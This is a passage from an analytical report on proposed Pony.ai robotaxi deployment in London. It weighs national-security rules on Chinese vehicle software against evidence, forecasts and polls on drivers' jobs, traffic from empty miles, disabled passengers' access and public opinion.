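The United States has gone furthest in restricting this technology. In January 2025 its Commerce Department adopted a rule against selling or importing passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian technology. The ban applies to automated driving and connectivity software from model year 2027, and to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. It depends on who made or controls the technology, so officials don't have to show that a particular company has misused data. Companies can apply for exemptions. Peng said in September 2025 that Pony.ai was keeping its research in America but minimising its commercial work there.

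Britain had no comparable ban by early December 2026. Ministers rely on the UN regulations, data protection law and case-by-case assessment. A government spokesperson promised The House "rigorous safety and cyber-security assessments" of every proposed deployment. However, according to Syrytczyk, some military officials have banned staff from connecting their phones to Chinese vehicles or discussing more sensitive matters inside them, although there is no national policy on Chinese vehicles at defence sites. In evidence to MPs, Professor Carr cited Huawei and restrictions on Chinese vehicles as examples of Britain's resistance to Chinese technology.

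The EU's approach is closer to Britain's than to America's. It applies the same UN regulations to new cars as Britain and has its own limits on sending personal data abroad. Its cap of 1,500 fully automated cars a year, reported by Popa, isn't a security measure. But The Next Web describes Brussels as increasingly nervous about Chinese technology, and in January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. Such a proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

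The British approach is the hardest for a London fleet partner to plan around, because ministers could change their minds after the partner had paid for hundreds of cars. Under the American rule, a buyer knows in advance that Pony.ai's software is a poor investment in the United States.

### Is any other connected car safer?

Waymo's and Wayve's cars also film pedestrians, receive software updates and could be targets for hackers. Ordinary new cars may do the same on a smaller scale. Britain already uses a lot of Chinese technology, so objecting to a few robotaxis can seem arbitrary.

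For privacy and hacking, a badly protected British server is no safer than a well-protected Chinese one, and the pilot scheme is right to set the same conditions for every operator. The Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse is among those who want Baidu's pilot stopped until the government can prove categorically that there is no risk to national security or public safety, a test no connected car from any country could pass.

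The comparison with private cars is weaker for control of a fleet. A private car usually has a driver who can take over, and it doesn't work all day under a central dispatcher. Syrytczyk also distinguishes between where a company makes a device and who controls it. Workers assemble iPhones in China, but Apple controls the operating system. Pony.ai develops the software that drives the Gen-7, so moving production to Europe would do little to change who controls the car.

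American law can also compel American companies to hand over data, including data stored abroad, so Waymo raises the same problem. The case for treating Pony.ai differently depends on a political judgement that China is more likely than the United States to act against Britain, and that a Chinese company would find it harder to refuse. That judgement is reasonable, but the precautions it justifies depend on the size of the fleet and whether the cars have safety drivers. Fifteen Pony.ai cars with safety drivers could do little to disrupt London. Before allowing 500 without drivers, the government should at least insist that somebody in Britain can inspect and block their software updates.

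## Forecasts, testimony and surveys on jobs, traffic and access

Even a safe and secure robotaxi service could take work from drivers, add to London's traffic or exclude disabled passengers. The London Assembly Transport Committee investigated these effects in 2026. It issued a call for evidence in May, questioned witnesses in June and published its report in October. London had no driverless service to measure, so much of the evidence is forecasts, testimony and opinion polls, often from people with a stake in the outcome.

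### Drivers, unions and Uber

London had 111,263 licensed private hire drivers in late July 2026, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL grants 701 new private hire driver licences in a SINGLE WEEK* (2026). It also had 16,484 taxi drivers in September 2025, according to TaxiPoint's *London's taxi industry continues slow decline in numbers* (2025), for a total of about 128,000. England had 417,300 licences in April 2026, 9% more than in 2024, according to TaxiPoint's *THE TRADE IS RETIRING*. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026) mentions "over 380,000" drivers whose livelihoods could be at risk. That figure is probably the 2024 total for England. The total for Britain is higher because it includes drivers in Scotland and Wales.

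A licensed driver may not work full time. According to Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), 61% of its drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week. The number of taxi drivers in London has been falling for years, and six in ten are now 56 or older, so retirement will shrink that trade with or without robotaxis. Private hire continues to grow, and many of the 701 people licensed in that one July week could still be driving when driverless cars become common.

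Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly Transport Committee, wrote in the October report that private hire drivers had told the committee they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". Their testimony is good evidence of how they feel, but they don't know better than anyone else how fast driverless cars will arrive.

Of two unions that represent drivers, the GMB wants retraining and new jobs for those who lose work, while the smaller IWGB wants the mayor to stop the rollout. GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'* calls on the Department for Transport and Transport for London (TfL) to start planning before any deployment. The IWGB's petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), warns that the cars will destroy "100,000s of jobs". The IWGB counts 300,000 drivers in the whole country, so the warning could come true only if robotaxis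 replaced most of them.

Uber's policy paper admits that automated cars could mean less work for many drivers in the long run, and that new jobs in maintenance and remote operations probably won't absorb most of the people affected. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects the change within a working lifetime, according to Angelo's *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (2026). These admissions are somewhat credible because they don't help Uber's case with regulators, although Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) presents the candour as part of a lobbying strategy.

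Uber proposes a "hybrid network", in which human drivers and robotaxis work on the same app. Drivers would cover busy periods, bad weather and places the robotaxis can't reach. The company argues that a slower change would give drivers time to adapt. That is plausible, but a hybrid network would also keep passengers on Uber's app instead of Waymo's, so Uber would have reason to recommend it even if it didn't help drivers.

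### Drivers' earnings in American cities

Uber supports its argument by comparing American cities. It says that in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where its drivers compete with robotaxis booked through a separate app, drivers' hourly earnings and the share of their time spent carrying passengers fell in 2025. In Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where the Uber app offers both robotaxis and human drivers, it says trips increased and earnings "stayed consistent". Uber doesn't give the size of these changes or explain how it measured them.

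The business group BusinessLDN made the same comparison in its evidence to the committee, *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation* (Richardson, 2026). The response cites Uber's paper, so it adds no independent support for the claim.

The number of robotaxis could explain the difference as well as the choice of app does. The committee's call for evidence cites unofficial estimates that Waymo was providing about one in four ride-hailing trips in San Francisco in 2025. A competitor of that size would probably reduce drivers' earnings on any app. To test Uber's explanation, researchers would need to compare drivers' pay after expenses in cities where robotaxis had a similar share of trips. Uber has most of the records for such a study and says it plans to support local research.

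### How many shifts could 400 cars replace?

An even split of the European plan would give London 400 Pony.ai cars. The table shows an estimate of how much work they could take from human drivers if they all ran without safety drivers. The 23 daily trips per car are Pony.ai's figure for China. Waymo's cars make about 24 a day, based on its 500,000 weekly rides and fleet of just over 3,000. The other inputs are assumptions.

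| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Robotaxi trips per day | 400 cars, 23 trips each | 9,200 |
| Trips that a human driver would have made | 80% of them | 7,360 |
| Drivers' shifts replaced per day | 12 trips in an eight-hour shift | 613 |
| Full-time drivers replaced | Five shifts a week each | 859 |

That is less than 1% of London's private hire drivers. If human drivers make only eight trips in a shift, the result rises to about 1,290 full-time drivers. Uber estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, most of them part-time. At that rate, 400 cars would do the work of about 1,600 people.

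New jobs would replace some of those lost. Assuming one remote assistant is on duty for every 30 cars, day and night, the fleet would need at least 56 assistants. Assuming one depot worker for every five cars, it would need another 80 people. Former drivers wouldn't necessarily get these 136 jobs, and the assistants might not be based in London.

If the loss were spread evenly among the 45,000 other drivers on Uber's app in London, each would lose about one trip a week. But the robotaxis would probably start in one small part of the city, and drivers who depend on that area would lose many more trips.

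With safety drivers on board, the same 400 cars would create work. If each ran for 16 hours a day, they would need 800 driver shifts, more than the 613 they replaced. So the threat to jobs depends mainly on when companies can remove the safety drivers and how large the fleets then become. On the same assumptions, 10,000 driverless cars from all companies would replace about 21,500 full-time drivers, equal to almost a fifth of all private hire drivers.

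### Where the 38,000 jobs come from

The UK government claimed in a 2022 policy paper, *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025*, that the British market for self-driving vehicles could be worth up to £42 billion by 2035 and create up to 38,000 jobs. Ministers have kept using the jobs figure. Wolmar complained in October 2026 that Heidi Alexander, as a transport minister, had quoted it without explaining how the jobs would be created.

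Both figures come from Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2020 edition of a study for the government. The Catapult, a state-backed innovation centre, worked on it with the consultancies Element Energy and Cambridge Econometrics, according to the UK government announcement.

The forecasters first estimated annual sales of Level 3 to 5 vehicles in Britain and abroad. They used past trade in similar products to estimate how much of the equipment and software British firms would supply. From the value of that output, they calculated how many workers would be needed to produce it, then used official multipliers to add jobs at suppliers. In their central scenario, there would be 23,400 direct jobs and 14,600 indirect ones in 2035, or 38,000 in all.

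The report does not subtract lost driving jobs, and it explicitly leaves out any fall in demand for "conventional taxi services", along with effects on car insurance. It calls the 23,400 direct jobs "net additional" because making self-driving equipment wouldn't displace existing work in car factories. It excludes another 49,000 jobs building the vehicles themselves, since these would mostly replace jobs building ordinary cars. The 23,400 figure therefore allows for displaced jobs in car manufacturing, but it isn't an estimate of the overall effect on employment.

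The £42 billion is the value of one year's sales and includes the price of the car as well as the self-driving technology. The forecasters expected the technology to account for only about 15% of the equivalent worldwide total. If the British proportion is similar, most of the £42 billion is money that people would have spent on cars anyway.

The central scenario could also be badly wrong. The forecasters' scenarios range from 8,000 to 53,800 direct jobs. Their forecast of £1.5 billion in British sales for 2025 now looks far too high, because hardly any cars at these levels were on sale in Britain that year. But the Bank of England and the Office for National Statistics reviewed their method, so Wolmar's description of the study as "hapless" seems unfair. Politicians who quote the job gains as if nobody would lose a job are more at fault.

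The forecast is a particularly poor guide to Pony.ai's effect on London. It covers all self-driving vehicles, including private cars and vans, and its jobs are in making the technology, not running taxis. The forecasters expected Britain to import much of the hardware. A fleet that also used Chinese software would support even fewer of these jobs, apart from some work adapting the system to British roads.

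### Empty cars and London's traffic targets

London's transport strategy aims to cut traffic by 10% to 15% and to have people make 80% of trips on foot, by bicycle or on public transport. Whether robotaxis would help meet these goals depends on how their passengers would otherwise have travelled, if at all.

Suppose a robotaxi drives three miles empty to pick someone up, then five miles with the passenger. If an ordinary Uber would have driven the same distance, traffic doesn't change. If the passenger would have driven their own car, the trip adds the three empty miles. If the passenger would have caught a bus, the trip adds all eight miles, because the bus still runs.

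Robotaxi operators may also have more reason than human drivers to keep their cars moving when business is slow. Uber points out that many drivers log off when demand drops because their time is valuable. The owner of a driverless car has no driver's time to account for, so keeping the car circling can be profitable as long as the likely fares exceed the cost of electricity and wear. This incentive grows as the cars become cheaper to run. London could weaken it by charging for empty miles or providing places to wait.

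Data from American streets give only a rough idea of how far robotaxis drive empty. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides and more than 4 million weekly miles average about eight miles per ride, but these totals don't separate empty miles from those with passengers. In the crash study by Teoh and colleagues, nearly half of the 64 crashed Waymo cars had nobody inside. If a car is as likely to crash with passengers as without them, nearly half of Waymo's driving was empty. But the sample is small and includes years when Waymo was still testing many of its cars.

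If 400 robotaxis in London each made 23 eight-mile trips a day, they would drive about 27 million miles a year. If 20% of passengers would otherwise have walked, cycled or used public transport, and the rest would have taken an ordinary Uber, the robotaxis would add about 5.4 million miles of traffic. That is about 0.03% of the roughly 20 billion vehicle miles driven on London's roads each year. Even if all of that 20% came from buses, buses would lose 1,840 passengers a day, compared with roughly 5 million daily bus journeys.

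With 10,000 cars, traffic would rise by about 0.7%, or by 1.7% if half the passengers came from public transport, walking and cycling. That would be a noticeable setback for a city trying to cut traffic by at least 10%.

Citywide averages also hide local jams. Ten robotaxis waiting outside a theatre could hold up several full buses but hardly change London's annual mileage. Russell's concerns in the committee's report are mostly local, and include pollution outside schools. Electric cars have no exhaust, but their tyres and brakes still produce dust.

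Uber argues that a busy hybrid network could reduce the number of cars needed, given the right rules on congestion charging and kerb space, but it doesn't estimate by how much. Richardson, whose organisation supports robotaxis, also warned the committee about robotaxis driving without passengers and asked for strong controls on this.

Wright says the committee wants operators to monitor and report their empty miles. Operators could do this cheaply because the cars already record where they go and when they carry a passenger, and the data would replace much of the guesswork above within a year. TfL would also have to survey passengers to find out how many had switched from buses.

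Thomas Ableman, a former TfL strategy director, told the committee that the focus on safety was drawing attention away from whether robotaxis "are useful", GB News reported. He thinks London should decide what the cars are for. A robotaxi that takes night-shift workers home from a hospital in outer London could fill a gap, while one that competes with the Victoria line at noon would mostly add traffic.

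### Disabled passengers

The automated cars on trial in London can't carry a passenger seated in a wheelchair, according to the committee, and companies propose to run them with no driver to help older or disabled people. Pony.ai's plan seems likely to have the same problem, because all three Gen-7 models are ordinary passenger cars. Wheelchair users who can't move to a car seat would need an adapted version.

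Most existing minicabs aren't wheelchair accessible either. About 34,500 of England's 342,300 licensed taxis and private hire vehicles are accessible, or one in ten, according to TaxiPoint's *New DfT data shows SEVEN English licensing authorities have ZERO wheelchair-accessible taxis*. But an Uber driver can fold a wheelchair and put it in the boot, and London's black cabs have ramps. If robotaxis took enough customers from black cabs to make more drivers leave the trade, wheelchair users could have fewer accessible vehicles than they do now.

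Other passengers need help that a ramp cannot provide. Uber mentions people with limited use of their hands and people who have trouble finding the pick-up point. The GMB says disabled passengers often rely on its members for help and reassurance. The union has an interest in saying so, but Uber agrees on this point.

Robotaxis appeal to some blind people, who can travel in them without depending on a stranger or risking a driver illegally turning away their guide dog. Finding the right car may be harder, because no driver can call out or walk over to meet them. Richardson cites Waymo's work with the Royal National Institute of Blind People as a good example of designing a service with its users.

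The industry body techUK argues that robotaxis could give older and disabled Londoners who can't drive better access to jobs and healthcare. The Department for Transport also expects them to give disabled passengers more independence, and is setting up a panel to advise on accessibility. These hopes are reasonable for people who can get in and out by themselves, but much less so for those who need help.

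For a company like Uber, the quickest solution is probably to send a human-driven accessible car whenever a passenger asks for one. This would be fair only if the car cost no more and came about as quickly. If most passengers wait five minutes and wheelchair users wait 25, the service isn't equal, even if the app offers accessible cars. TfL could ask applicants for waiting times during the talks before it gives consent.

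The committee also heard no convincing plan to protect passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. Remote staff can call an ambulance but can't give first aid. Removing the driver protects passengers from the small number of drivers who attack or harass them, but not from other passengers.

Access also depends on where the cars operate. Uber says robotaxis in San Francisco have spread through some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods but not into nearby Oakland. Uber has an interest in criticising a rival's service, but its account is plausible because companies want plenty of passengers and streets that are easy to drive on. Richardson expects some of the biggest benefits in outer London, where there is less public transport. Without a requirement to serve those areas, a company with a small fleet would have little commercial reason to start there.

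### What Londoners think

The best recent survey of Londoners is a YouGov poll that the committee commissioned, described in the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026). YouGov questioned 1,053 adults online between 12 and 19 June 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the city. The question described the vehicles as self-driving cars "operated for a ridesharing company" and asked whether people supported or opposed their use in London "in principle".

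According to the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 42% of respondents were opposed and 29% in favour, with the rest neutral or unsure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 23% of the sample strongly opposed and 7% strongly in favour. The committee is sceptical about robotaxis, but the poll's wording seems neutral, and the gap is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

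Survey respondents could choose up to three concerns. Nearly half (48%) chose the car's ability to handle unexpected situations, 41% road danger and 39% technical failure. A quarter chose job losses. Only 6% chose congestion, one of the committee's main worries. That doesn't mean they would tolerate more traffic, because more people might have chosen congestion if they could have picked more than three concerns.

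Other polls also found more doubt than enthusiasm:

- In a YouGov poll of October 2025, which Richardson cites, 79% of Britons had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver.
- HPI, a company that sells vehicle history checks, found in February 2025 that Londoners trusted the technology more than people in any other region. Even so, only 21% of them said they would trust a driverless car or feel comfortable in one, according to Richardson.
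- Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), a poll of UK adults in April for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport, found that a slim majority could name at least one benefit. The most common single answer, however, was that there were none.
- In a national survey reported in Highways News' *Britons 'cautious but curious' about driverless taxis*, 70.2% said robotaxis must be fully accessible, with features such as wheelchair ramps.

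Few of the people surveyed can have tried a robotaxi. The London poll came before Uber and Wayve's service opened, and attitudes could improve with experience or worsen after a serious crash. Surveys are also poor forecasts of sales. In the London poll, 29% said they were likely to use a robotaxi, including 7% who said "very likely". That 7% represents about half a million adults, more than enough to keep a few hundred cars busy. Public opposition is therefore a bigger problem for Pony.ai in dealing with City Hall than in finding customers.

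### A fair transition for drivers

The committee wants TfL to seek a "fair transition" for private hire drivers, with funding for the sector. EconoTimes reported that this would include retraining and help finding other work. Elly Baker, the committee's deputy chair and Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, said in a statement published by the GMB that London must be ready to refuse robotaxis if they can't meet the needs of all Londoners.

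Lord Hendy, a transport minister, expects the first services to be small and to complement human drivers, according to TaxiPoint. TaxiPoint also reported that the Department for Transport, in another reply, said it would keep talking to unions but described no retraining or compensation scheme. Hendy is probably right about the first few years, but planning early would still help, because someone who borrows money for a minicab today may be repaying it when large driverless fleets arrive.

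A small charge on driverless trips could fund the support, and it would raise more money as the fleets grew. At 50p a trip, the 400 cars in the example would raise about £1.7 million a year, or nearly £2,000 for each of the 859 full-time drivers they replaced. That could pay for a short training course but wouldn't replace lost earnings for long.

### techUK's case for approval

In July, techUK asked the committee to support approval. It argued that robotaxis would improve mobility, make roads safer and create jobs in manufacturing, maintenance and AI. Its members have a stake in the outcome, so its forecasts deserve the same caution as the unions'. techUK doesn't estimate how many drivers would lose work, and even Uber doubts that most of them would find work in the new roles.

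techUK also says that 88% of collisions in Great Britain involve human error. Robotaxis wouldn't necessarily prevent all of those, since many collisions have several causes and software makes mistakes of its own. Its statement that companies had tested in London since 2017 "without serious incident" is more relevant, but safety drivers were on board to prevent such incidents. techUK may also have written it before the Old Kent Road collision, which happened the day after the committee's deadline for evidence.

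Both techUK and the committee want TfL to set out clearly what it expects of operators. The committee wants this guidance to include firm conditions on safety, accessibility and data, while techUK wants it to speed up approval.
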